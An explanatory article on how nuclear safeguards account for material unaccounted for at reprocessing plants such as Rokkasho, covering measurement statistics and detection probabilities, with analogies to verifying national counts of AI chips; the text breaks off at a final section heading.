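# Material unaccounted for at large nuclear plants, and what it implies for counting AI chips

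## How nuclear material is accounted for, and why chip counters look at it

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of nuclear material a plant should hold according to its records and the amount its operator measures. US texts call it the inventory difference. Any plant that handles uranium or plutonium as a liquid, gas or powder has to expect some MUF, because nobody can measure material in those forms exactly. MUF is usually small compared with the amount the plant processes, but at a large plutonium plant it can still be large compared with the amount needed for a bomb. An inspector cannot tell from the figure alone whether it comes from measurement error or theft.

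The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, has dealt with this problem for decades. People who study AI governance now have reason to take an interest too, because training and running large AI models takes many specialised chips, and several proposals for international AI rules depend on knowing how many each country has. Nuclear accounting is a long-running example of an outside body checking what a state declares about its stock of something dangerous.

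### What a reprocessing plant does

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors make it. When uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Spent reactor fuel therefore contains some plutonium, along with a lot of leftover uranium and the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium and uranium from the rest of the spent fuel so that they can go into new fuel. Inspectors watch these plants closely because separated plutonium can also go into a weapon without further enrichment.

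The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, a 2019 guide for engineers, describes how material moves through a plant. Fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of metal-clad rods, and goes into storage. Nobody can yet measure the plutonium inside an intact spent assembly well at a reasonable cost, so the plant's records start with a figure the sender calculated from the fuel's history in the reactor. The plant then dissolves the fuel behind heavy shielding and runs the solution into a calibrated tank called the input accountability tank. The operator makes the first good measurement there, multiplying the volume or weight of the solution by the plutonium concentration found in a sample. A chemical process then separates the plutonium, uranium and waste, and the plant loads the purified product into sealed containers.

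The legal reason for keeping international accounts of nuclear material is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify the promise through measures called safeguards. In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, these cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. The operator keeps the accounts, the state reports them to the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors check them against their own measurements. The five nuclear-weapon states can offer plants for inspection under voluntary agreements. MUF can arise in both groups of states and is calculated the same way in each.

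### One balance, step by step

Nuclear material is accounted for within a *material balance area*, a plant or part of one where the operator can determine both how much material crosses the boundary and how much is inside at stocktaking. In the IAEA's example, a reprocessing plant might have four: one for receiving and dissolving the fuel, one for the chemical process, one for waste and one for the finished product. Having several areas helps to locate a discrepancy. If the sender's calculated figure for the fuel was wrong, the error shows up in the first area as a *shipper-receiver difference*, the gap between what the sender stated and what the receiver measured, and is kept separate from any discrepancies in the chemical process.

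The period of account runs from one physical stocktaking to the next, commonly a year. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, gives the balance for that period as

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Take a chemical process area with these figures for plutonium:

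- The opening stocktaking finds 10 kg in the tanks and pipes (PB).
- During the year 100 kg arrive from the dissolving area (X).
- During the year 90 kg leave, nearly all as product and a little as measured waste (Y).
- The closing stocktaking finds 15 kg (PE).

The first three figures give the *book inventory*, the amount that should be there: 10 + 100 − 90 = 20 kg. The operator has found 15 kg, so MUF is 20 − 15 = 5 kg.

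A positive MUF is an apparent loss. If the closing stocktaking had found 25 kg, MUF would have been −5 kg, an apparent gain. British official figures have used the opposite convention, with a minus sign for a loss, so it helps to check which convention a table uses.

The word "apparent" matters in both cases because measurement errors alone can produce a difference. If the instruments on the input tank read 1 percent high, the books show 100 kg when the area received about 99 kg, and at the end of the year about 1 kg that never existed seems to be missing. Errors in the other three terms can push the result up or down in the same way. Plutonium also sticks to equipment. *Hold-up* is the material that remains in pipes, filters and vessels after the plant has shut down, and the operator has to estimate most of it from models that are less exact than ordinary measurements. Some of it comes out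 when staff clean the equipment, and some only when they dismantle the plant. If the estimate was too low, the difference counts towards MUF until someone finds the material, and the books may show a gain in the year they find it.

Y also includes waste and radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, one of the isotopes in reactor plutonium, has a half-life of 14.35 years, so nearly 5 percent of it decays into americium each year. An operator who forgot to subtract this would see an apparent loss caused entirely by decay.

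The balance is informative only if each of its terms is measured independently. Plutonium in waste is awkward to measure, but if a plant instead recorded as waste whatever went into the process and did not come out as product, MUF would be zero every year by construction, whether or not anyone was stealing.

A thief with access to the books can also make MUF zero. In the example, suppose somebody takes 5 kg and records the year's outgoing material as 95 kg instead of 90. The book inventory drops to 15 kg and the stocktaking finds 15 kg, so MUF is zero. The IAEA lists overstated shipments and understated receipts among the known methods of concealment, which is why inspectors measure some of the material themselves instead of only checking the operator's arithmetic. In a simpler method on the list, *diversion into MUF*, the thief leaves the records alone and relies on everyone mistaking the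 loss for measurement error.

The next period opens with the 15 kg that the operator found, so the 5 kg drop out of the running account. If a plant lost 5 kg every year, each year's opening inventory would show no sign of the earlier losses. For this reason the IAEA also adds up the MUFs of successive periods, with their signs, as *cumulative MUF*. The intermediate inventories cancel in that sum, because each one closes one period and opens the next. Cumulative MUF is therefore a single balance over all the years, equal to the first inventory, plus all receipts, minus all shipments, minus the last inventory.

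### How much matters, and how soon

To judge whether an amount such as 5 kg is large, the IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235), it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts that sustain a chain reaction. The 5 kg in the example is less than one significant quantity, but the total over two such years would exceed it. A tonne of plutonium is 125 significant quantities, and the largest plants separate several tonnes a year.

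The IAEA also aims to detect a theft before the material can be made into a bomb. To decide how quickly it must do so, it starts from *conversion time*, its estimate of how long it would take to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide or nitrate, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
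| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume an adversary who has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and tested the rest of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. Reprocessing shortens the time for plutonium from months to weeks.

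The IAEA's inspection goal for a plant therefore has two components. The quantity component requires enough checking to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity over the whole balance period, including in small portions (a *protracted loss*). The timeliness component requires checks during the year to detect an *abrupt loss*, a significant quantity taken at once. The timeliness goal follows conversion time, so for plutonium already separated from spent fuel it has to be on the scale of weeks, which an annual stocktaking cannot meet.

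Some parts of a reprocessing plant are harder to verify than others. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper on early experience with the problem, describes the spent fuel pond and the plutonium product store as relatively simple to verify, because the material there stays put. The running process between them was difficult to verify and needed methods designed for each plant.

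### Material to measure and items to count

A second reason the pond and the product store are easier is the form of the material they hold. The IAEA distinguishes *item form*, meaning individually identifiable units such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, from *bulk form*, meaning loose material such as liquid, gas or powder. An *item facility* holds only items and never opens them. Most reactors are item facilities, and so are stores for reactor fuel. A *bulk-handling plant*, such as a reprocessing plant, enrichment plant or fuel factory, processes loose material.

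The meaning of a non-zero MUF depends on the kind of area it comes from. The IAEA says that MUF should be zero in a material balance area that holds only items, and that any other value points to a problem that must be investigated. Suppose a fuel store lists 500 assemblies and an inspector counts 499. Measurement error can't explain the difference, so either the list is wrong or an assembly is missing, and the inspector works through the records to find out which. In a bulk area, a non-zero MUF is normal, and a result of exactly zero year after year would be strange enough to justify checking the records. The operator, the state and the IAEA each compare a bulk area's MUF with the standard error of MUF, which is the spread that measurement error alone would produce.

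Even when the count in a fuel store is correct, someone may have replaced an assembly with a dummy, or removed a few rods from one and left the outside intact. Inspectors therefore also read identification numbers, check seals and take radiation measurements on a sample of the items. Counting assemblies also doesn't measure how much plutonium they hold. In a spent fuel pond, the recorded amount of plutonium can still be the sender's calculation even when the number of assemblies is exactly right.

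An object is treated as an item, rather than as bulk material, only if someone gives it an identity, records it, and keeps the record attached to it as it moves. Fuel pellets are small, solid, separate objects that a person could count in principle, but the IAEA treats a large number of them as bulk material if nobody identifies each one for the accounts.

### The same gap in a count of chips

Governments and researchers already estimate how many AI chips different countries have, mainly from manufacturers' production and sales and from trade data. If states agreed to declare their chips or to keep below some limit, verifiers would want to compare each state's declaration with such an estimate. The two would never match exactly, because some chips fail and are scrapped, others change hands through resellers or smugglers, and converting dollar sales into a number of chips requires assuming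 a price. This chip balance resembles the nuclear one in form, since both subtract the amount someone declares or counts from the amount that should exist.

The statistics of MUF are relevant to chips when nobody has recorded them one by one. Chips are separate solid objects, so a warehouse of them is more like the fuel store than the tanks of a reprocessing plant, and with a complete record every missing chip would be a finding. But an estimate built from production and trade data is not a count, and unrecorded chips are in much the same position as the pellets. A verifier could face a gap of many thousands of chips with an innocent explanation available for all of them, and a state that wanted to hide chips could rely on that. The verifier therefore needs a way to judge when a gap is meaningful.

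## The standard error of the balance and the test built on it

Operators and inspectors compare MUF with its standard error, sigma (σ), which is the standard deviation due to measurement error alone. They calculate sigma from the known errors of the individual measurements. If a plant with no diversion could repeat the same year many times with the same kind of instruments, about two thirds of the MUF values would lie within one sigma of zero.

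### One batch of dissolved fuel

Take an input accountability tank that holds 1,000 litres of dissolved fuel with 2 grams of plutonium per litre. The plutonium in the batch is

mass = volume × concentration = 1,000 litres × 2 g per litre = 2 kg

The operator works out the volume from the pressure of the liquid, using an earlier calibration of the tank. A laboratory measures the concentration in a sample of a few millilitres. If it reports the result as grams of plutonium per gram of solution, the operator also needs the density to convert it to grams per litre. A 1 percent error in any of these figures makes the mass wrong by 1 percent.

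The errors are of two kinds, and safeguards statisticians write them separately:

measured mass = true mass × (1 + R + S)

R is the random error, which takes a new value for every batch, for example because a sample happens to be slightly richer than the rest of the tank. S is the systematic error, which stays the same over a series of batches. If a tank's calibration is 0.1 percent too high, every volume measured in it will be too high by the same percentage until someone recalibrates it. Sampling also has a systematic error, because the airlift that draws the sample out of the tank causes some evaporation. Operators can estimate part of S by measuring standards of known content, and then correct for that part, but some unknown error always remains.

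The main reference for the size of these errors is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). It lists the random and systematic standard deviations that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve on a single measurement under normal conditions. These values are benchmarks, and operators have no legal duty to meet them. The IAEA issued the first set in 1993 and revised it roughly every ten years. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes a switch to continuous review, which lets the IAEA update a value whenever needed.

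| Plutonium measurement | Random error, % | Systematic error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, accountability tank in a new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Volume, accountability tank in an older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Density, accountability tank | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sampling of dissolved fuel | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dissolved fuel, isotope dilution mass spectrometry | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dissolved fuel, hybrid K-edge densitometry | 0.8 | 0.5 |
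| Sampling of plutonium nitrate product | 0.2 | not yet set |
| Plutonium nitrate product, titration | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Can of plutonium oxide, neutron counting | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Waste drum, neutron counting | 10 | 5 |

The two methods for dissolved fuel differ in speed as well as accuracy. In isotope dilution, the laboratory adds a known amount of a particular isotope to the sample and calculates the original content from the change in isotope ratios. Hybrid K-edge densitometry uses X-rays and needs much less preparation. Cipiti, Flores and Havrilla reported in *Systems Analysis of hiRX for Improved Reprocessing Safeguards* (2012) that X-ray results could be ready in a day, while isotope dilution could take ten working days. The large European plants therefore used the X-ray method on every batch and checked only about a tenth of the samples with isotope dilution. The paper quotes the 2010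 edition's target values for the X-ray method, which are unchanged in the 2022 edition.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a batch in a new tank, measured with isotope dilution, the random errors are 0.05 percent for volume, 0.05 percent for density, 0.3 percent for sampling and 0.2 percent for analysis, which combine to 0.37 percent. The systematic errors combine in the same way to 0.30 percent. For 2 kg of plutonium, that is 7.3 grams of random error and 6.1 grams of systematic error. Sampling and analysis account for nearly all of both, so a better tank gauge would hardly reduce either.

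### Adding up a hundred batches

If the plant processes 100 such batches in a year, 200 kg in all, the random errors partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches. The random error for 100 batches is therefore ten times that for one batch, or 73 grams.

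The systematic error doesn't cancel. If the first batch reads 6 grams high because of a faulty calibration, so do the other 99, and the total is about 600 grams too high. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the variance of a sum of n measurements as

variance of the total = n × (random variance) + n² × (systematic variance)

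The two errors were about the same size for one batch, but over the year the systematic error is eight times as large as the random error. The random error has fallen from 0.37 percent of a batch to 0.04 percent of the 200 kg, while the systematic error is still 0.30 percent. Measuring the same plutonium in more, smaller batches would reduce the random error further but not the systematic error.

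If the plant recalibrates every quarter and each calibration has an independent error, the four errors partly cancel and the systematic error for the year falls by half. An error common to all four calibrations, such as a wrong value for the reference material, is not reduced.

Estimates of the number of AI chips can contain the same kind of error. If an analyst divides sales revenue by an assumed price that is 10 percent too high, the resulting estimate is about 9 percent too low, whether it covers a hundred sales or a hundred thousand.

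Laboratories usually attach one overall uncertainty to a result, following an international guide called the GUM. When experts reviewed the target values in 2010, some questioned why the IAEA listed two figures. The people who evaluate material balances replied that they could not work out from a single figure how the error grows when they add up measurements. According to the IAEA, *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis*, a later joint paper by laboratory and safeguards specialists, showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. The target values now give a combined figure next to the two components.

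### From the batches to sigma

MUF has four terms: the opening inventory PB, the receipts X, the shipments Y and the closing inventory PE. Subtracting a term does not subtract its error, because an error in the amount shipped shifts MUF just as much as an error in the amount received. The variances of independent errors therefore all add, whatever the sign of the term. Bonner and colleagues write out the sum for a simple plant with one input, one output and one inventory. Extended to flows that the operator measures in n equal batches, it is

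σ² = X²(r²/n + s²) + Y²(r²/n + s²) + (PB² + PE²)r² + (PE − PB)²s²

Here r and s are the random and systematic measurement errors, as fractions of the amount measured, and they differ for receipts, shipments and inventories. The last term contains only the change in inventory. An instrument that reads 1 percent high at both stocktakings adds 1 percent to both PB and PE, and since MUF contains PB minus PE, the two errors cancel if the inventories are equal.

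Suppose that the plant also ships 200 kg in 100 batches, measured by titration, and holds 20 kg at each stocktaking, with a random error of 1 percent. The contributions to sigma are then:

| Term | Amount | Random error | Systematic error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 200 kg | 0.07 kg | 0.61 kg | 0.61 kg |
| Shipments | 200 kg | 0.05 kg | 0.37 kg | 0.38 kg |
| Both inventories | 20 kg each | 0.28 kg | 0 | 0.28 kg |
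| MUF | | 0.30 kg | 0.71 kg | 0.77 kg |

Sigma is 0.77 kg, or 0.4 percent of throughput. Most of it comes from the systematic error in the receipts. If the plant relied on the faster X-ray method for its dissolved fuel, sigma would rise to about 1.2 kg.

A real plant would probably do worse than this example, which leaves out waste and hold-up and treats the whole inventory as one well-measured quantity. The IAEA has separate expected values for complete balances, which are 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, 0.5 percent for plants that make plutonium fuel, 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment plants, and 25 percent for separate waste stores. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and has never revised them. It still accepts them as an overall limit, but notes that they reflect what operators could achieve decades ago. At 1 percent of throughput, sigma for the 200 kg plant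 is 2 kg, and the calculations below use that more cautious figure.

### The alarm threshold

The test starts from the assumption that nothing is missing, so that MUF varies around zero with standard deviation sigma. The evaluator raises an alarm if

MUF > z × σ

where z is a number chosen in advance. A larger z means fewer false alarms, but it also means that more real losses go unnoticed. With z = 1.645, an honest plant has a 5 percent chance of an alarm each time it closes its balance. At the 200 kg plant, the threshold would be 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 kg.

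If somebody removes an amount M and leaves the records alone, MUF varies around M instead of zero, with the same spread. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

- M is the amount missing, in kilograms.
- σ is the standard error of MUF, so M/σ is the size of the loss in standard errors.
- z is the threshold, also in standard errors.
- Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity turns out less than x standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50 percent, and Φ(1.645) is 95 percent.

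For a loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, M/σ is 4. Subtracting 1.645 leaves 2.355, and Φ(2.355) gives a detection probability of 99 percent. The probability falls to 64 percent for a theft of 4 kg and 26 percent for 2 kg. A loss exactly as large as the threshold has an even chance of detection, because measurement error is as likely to push MUF below the threshold as above it.

A common goal is a 95 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent false alarm rate. The threshold must then lie 1.645 standard errors above zero, and the loss another 1.645 above the threshold. The smallest loss that the test detects reliably is therefore 3.29 sigma, or 6.6 kg at this plant. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium this reliably, a plant needs a sigma of no more than 8/3.29 = 2.4 kg, however much material it processes.

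Practice varies on the choice of z. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, put it between 2 and 3, and the IAEA gives 1 percent as a typical false alarm probability. For the 200 kg plant the options look like this:

| z | False alarm probability | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting 8 kg | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
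| 1.645 | 5% | 3.3 kg | 99% | 6.6 kg |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.0 kg | 98% | 7.3 kg |
| 2.33 | 1% | 4.7 kg | 95% | 7.9 kg |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.0 kg | 84% | 9.3 kg |

These figures apply to a test for losses only. The IAEA can also test for gains, since a large unexplained gain means something is wrong with the accounts. If it splits the same false alarm probability between losses and gains, the threshold for a loss rises.

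The calculation also assumes that MUF follows a normal distribution. The usual justification is that MUF combines many measurements, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a normal distribution. This works well for random errors but is less convincing for systematic errors, which may come from a handful of calibrations. However, Bonner and colleagues also support the assumption by citing years of experience with balances at most plants.

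### Reading the result

An alarm means that measurement error is unlikely to explain MUF. Theft is one other possible explanation, and another is a mistake such as a mistyped weight, which sigma doesn't cover. Sigma will also be too small if the plant has underestimated the uncertainty of its hold-up. An alarm is therefore a reason to recheck records, remeasure material and look inside equipment.

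A false alarm probability of 5 percent is the chance that a balance with no theft sets off an alarm, not the chance that a given alarm is false. If 8 kg were stolen in one of 1,000 annual balances from plants like this one, the test would very probably detect the theft, but it would also produce about 50 alarms for balances with no theft. Only about 2 percent of the alarms would be due to theft. That share would be higher if thefts were more common, but the test doesn't measure how common they are.

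The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that nothing was taken. At the 200 kg plant, a theft of 2 kg would fail to trigger an alarm about three times out of four. If the year's MUF is 1 kg, the range of two sigma on either side runs from a gain of 3 kg to a loss of 5 kg, so the result is compatible with no loss and with a loss of more than half a significant quantity.

The detection formula also assumes that nobody has falsified the records, but false entries can hide a loss from MUF entirely. The IAEA calls entries such as waste and radioactive decay *MUF tuners*, because an operator could adjust them to give MUF any desired value if nobody verified them.

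The inspectors' own measurements can reveal such a loss. Suppose the plant ships its 200 kg in 100 cans, and somebody has removed 30 grams from each can without changing the recorded weights. The books show 200 kg shipped when only 197 kg left the plant, so the missing 3 kg do not appear in MUF. Inspectors measure ten cans and find on average 30 grams less than the operator declared. Projected onto all 100 cans, the difference is 3 kg. Safeguards statisticians call this projected difference the *D statistic*. The IAEA can then recalculate the balance with the inspectors' figures instead of the operator's, and the new balance will show the loss.

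The D statistic has a standard error of its own, which can be large because inspectors often use portable instruments. With the target values for neutron counting of plutonium oxide, the inspectors' errors alone would give the projected difference a standard error of about 1.2 kg. A difference of 3 kg would be two and a half times that, which would trigger an alarm at some thresholds but not others.

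### Who estimates sigma

So far we have treated sigma as known. But somebody has to estimate it, and much of the information comes from the operator whose accounts the test is meant to check. The IAEA acknowledges that evaluators have traditionally treated the estimate as if it were the true value.

An operator who exaggerates the plant's measurement errors raises the alarm threshold. If the true sigma at the 200 kg plant is 2 kg but the operator persuades everyone that it is 4 kg, the threshold at z = 1.645 doubles to 6.6 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss falls from 99 to 76 percent. If the operator persuades them that it is 6 kg, the chance falls to 17 percent. Underestimating sigma hurts honest operators by causing more false alarms. With a true sigma of 3 kg and an estimate of 2 kg, the false alarm probability is almost 14 percent instead of 5.

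Honest estimates of measurement error are often too low. One way to estimate an error is to add up the contributions from every known source. Another is to compare repeated or independent measurements, which often differ by more than that total predicts. Metrologists call the excess *dark uncertainty*. Burr and colleagues describe drums of uranium oxide for which the calculated random error was about 1 percent or less, but comparisons gave 2 to 4 percent. Part of the reason is that inspectors take their instruments to plants where conditions vary, and measure items that differ from the ones used for calibration.

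The main answer to these problems is to estimate the errors from paired measurements of the same items, one by the operator and one by an inspector. The IAEA has collected such pairs for more than 30 years, and they are the starting point for most of the target values.

The statistician Frank Grubbs devised a method for working out how much of a disagreement is the operator's error and how much the inspector's, without either having to measure an item more than once. When an item contains more plutonium than average, both readings tend to be high, but their random errors are unrelated. The covariance of the two sets of readings, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, therefore estimates the variance of the true contents. Subtracting it from the variance of the operator's readings leaves the variance of the operator's random errors, and the same subtraction works for the inspector.

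Bonner and colleagues use a simulated example in which the true contents vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the operator's random error is 1 unit and the inspector's is 3. Within one inspection, the operator's readings would have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, the inspector's 1 + 9 = 10, and the covariance would be 1. Subtracting the covariance from each variance gives 1 and 9, whose square roots match the random errors of 1 and 3. Analysts estimate the systematic errors from how the average readings shift between inspections, after allowing for the other sources of variation.

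The answers are much less exact with real data. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues with five inspections of ten items each, the estimate of the operator's random error was uncertain by 8 to 37 percent, depending on the shape of the error distribution, and the estimate of the systematic error by about 50 percent. The uncertainty in the systematic error is a problem because that error matters most over a whole year, and each inspection period provides only one new example of it.

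Bonner and colleagues test a newer method, approximate Bayesian computation, intended to extract more information from the same data. The analyst starts with a range of plausible error sizes, simulates data for many of them, and keeps the sizes whose simulated data resemble the real measurements. This gives a range for each error instead of a single figure. In the tests, ranges that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so, even when the errors did not follow a normal distribution. When the true errors varied more widely than the analyst had assumed at the start, the success rate dropped to about 90 percent.

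Uncertainty in sigma can make a quoted detection probability much less certain than it looks, depending on the test. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly balances with a loss spread over four months, and let the random error be uncertain by 30 percent and the systematic error by 50 percent. For a test on the running total of MUF, the detection probability was 50 percent when the errors were known exactly, but could be anywhere from 11 to 92 percent when they were uncertain. For some other tests on the same series, it stayed above 96 percent.

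Paired measurements reduce the dependence on the operator but don't remove it. Grubbs's method assumes that the operator has not falsified the readings, so analysts should apply it only to data with no sign of tampering. An error that the operator and the inspector share, for instance because both rely on the same tank calibration, does not show up in the difference between their results. Inspectors also compare a plant's sigma with the IAEA's expected values for complete balances. If the operator of the 200 kg plant claimed a sigma of 4 kg, it would be twice the 1 percent expected for plutonium reprocessing, and the operator would have to explain why.

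## Why one percent is too much at Rokkasho

Japan designed its Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 percent of that fuel is plutonium, so at full capacity the plant would separate about 8,000 kg of it a year, 40 times the output of the 200 kg plant in the examples above. *Banning Plutonium Separation* (von Hippel and Takubo, 2022) describes Japan as the only state without nuclear weapons that still reprocesses. Because Japan has no nuclear weapons, IAEA safeguards are compulsory at Rokkasho.

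Rokkasho has separated plutonium only in test runs and has never run at full capacity, so the full-capacity figures below are projections. When von Hippel and Takubo wrote, the plant had been under construction for three decades and Japan expected to open it soon. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has repeatedly postponed completion, and the plant was still not in regular operation in late 2026.

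### The annual test at full capacity

With the IAEA's expected value of 1 percent for reprocessing plants, sigma at Rokkasho is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts, gives the same figures in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*. If the evaluator accepts a 5 percent false alarm probability, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. For a loss of one significant quantity,

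detection probability = Φ(8/80 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.545) = 6 percent

The alarm would go off in 5 percent of years even if nothing were stolen, and the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb raises that chance by only about one percentage point. An inspector who ignored the material balance and investigated years picked at random would do almost as well. To take that much in a year, a thief would need to remove only 22 grams a day, a thousandth of the plutonium passing through the plant.

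The test is more likely to detect much larger losses. It has a 26 percent chance of detecting a loss of 80 kg, a 50 percent chance at 132 kg, and a 95 percent chance at 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

Accepting more false alarms would not solve the problem. To detect an 8 kg loss with 95 percent probability, the evaluator would have to lower the alarm threshold to −124 kg. Every balance would then trigger an alarm unless it showed an apparent gain of at least 124 kg, so there would be false alarms in 94 percent of years with no actual loss.

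Adding up several years of balances doesn't help much either. Suppose someone takes 8 kg every year for ten years, 80 kg in all. If the errors in different years are independent, the standard error of cumulative MUF grows to 80 × √10 = 253 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss is 9 percent. If the same systematic errors persist, the standard error is closer to 800 kg and the chance is still 6 percent.

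### The accuracy the plant would need

To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a missing 8 kg, any plant needs a sigma of no more than 2.4 kg. At Rokkasho, that is 0.03 percent of annual throughput, about 33 times smaller than the expected 1 percent. A plant that achieves 1 percent can meet this goal only if it processes at most 243 kg of plutonium a year. At full capacity, Rokkasho would process that much in about 11 days.

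Earlier plants under IAEA safeguards were much closer to this limit. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, review the IAEA's experience from the first inspections to Rokkasho. The WAK plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, and the plant at Tokai, Japan, had an annual throughput of around 100 tonnes of fuel. If Tokai's fuel was also about 1 percent plutonium, an annual balance with a sigma of 1 percent would perform as follows:

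| Plant | Plutonium per year | Sigma | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example plant | 200 kg | 2 kg | 99% |
| WAK, Germany | 300 kg | 3 kg | 85% |
| Tokai, Japan | 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 20% |
| Rokkasho, Japan | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |

A 1 percent error is too much at a large plant because the error grows with throughput, while the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon stays the same. Estimates of a country's AI chips have the same problem. An error of 1 percent is 1,000 chips in a stock of 100,000 and 10,000 in a stock of a million, but the number of chips needed to train a particular model doesn't depend on how many the country has.

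One percent may be too pessimistic for a modern plant. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* applies it to a cheaper inspection scheme that it proposes for existing plants in nuclear-weapon states, and puts the uncertainty under full safeguards only marginally lower. The conclusion survives a considerable improvement, though:

| Sigma, share of throughput | Sigma at Rokkasho | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected with 95% probability |
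|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 0.7% | 56 kg | 7% | 184 kg |
| 0.36% | 29 kg | 9% | 95 kg |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |

The 0.36 percent row applies if the operator meets the IAEA's 2022 target values for systematic error in both the dissolved fuel and a plutonium nitrate product, and every other source of error is zero. The 0.1 percent row would require still better measurements. In *The Evolution of Technical Verification Methods in International Safeguards*, a panel discussion published in 2009 by the US national laboratory PNNL, Erwin Kuhn, formerly of the IAEA, put the error in the best laboratory measurement of plutonium in dissolved spent fuel at about 0.1 percent. That figure excludes errors in tank volume and sampling.

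Measurement error in the waste alone could use up the whole allowance of 2.4 kg. According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, typically less than 0.5 percent of a plant's plutonium ends up in waste, where measurements are uncertain by 5 to 25 percent. At Rokkasho, 0.5 percent would be 40 kg a year. If all the waste measurements shared the same error, the total error would be between 2 and 10 kg.

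### Why more samples do not help

Taking more measurements would not be enough to reach 0.03 percent, because it reduces random error as a share of the total but not systematic error. Suppose Rokkasho receives its 8,000 kg in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement has a random error of 0.5 percent and a systematic error of 0.5 percent. Each error is 0.1 kg for one batch. Over the year, the random error grows by the square root of 400, to 2 kg, and the systematic error grows by a factor of 400, to 40 kg.

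The random error contributes almost nothing to the combined error of 40.05 kg. If the operator drew four independent samples from each batch instead of one, the random error would fall from 2 kg to 1 kg, but the combined error would fall only to 40.01 kg. Even with no random error, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would be only 7 percent.

The systematic error is therefore the one to reduce, but the target is hard to meet. If the random error is 2 kg and the total allowance is 2.4 kg, the systematic error can be only about 1.4 kg, because the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total. That is 0.017 percent of throughput, about a thirtieth of the 0.5 percent in the example. This calculation covers only the receipts, and errors in the shipments and inventories would have to fit within the same allowance.

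Recalibration alone couldn't bring 40 kg down to 1.4 kg. Even if every new calibration had an independent error, the operator would need more than 800 a year, or two for every batch.

### What a test run recorded

Japan has published yearly figures on its separated plutonium since 1994 as a transparency measure, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2009). The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reproduced Rokkasho's account for 2007, a year of test operation. The account covers the plant from the separation process to the product store. This part of the plant began the year with 737 kg of plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg, shipped none and ended with 2,612 kg. MUF was 1.3 kg. The table lists it as −1.3 because it reduced the recorded stock, which the IAEA's convention treats as an apparent loss.

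A discrepancy this small would be unusual if the measurement error were 1 percent. One percent of 1,880 kg is about 19 kg, and with a standard deviation of that size, a plant with no diversion would come within 1.3 kg of zero only about one year in 18. Either the operator measured considerably better than 1 percent or the errors happened to cancel, and we can't tell which from a single balance.

The small figure is also weak evidence that nobody took anything. If sigma was 19 kg, the two-sigma range runs from an apparent gain of 36 kg to a loss of 39 kg, and the alarm test would have had only an 11 percent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg.

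### Miller's 246 kilograms and the goal the IAEA dropped

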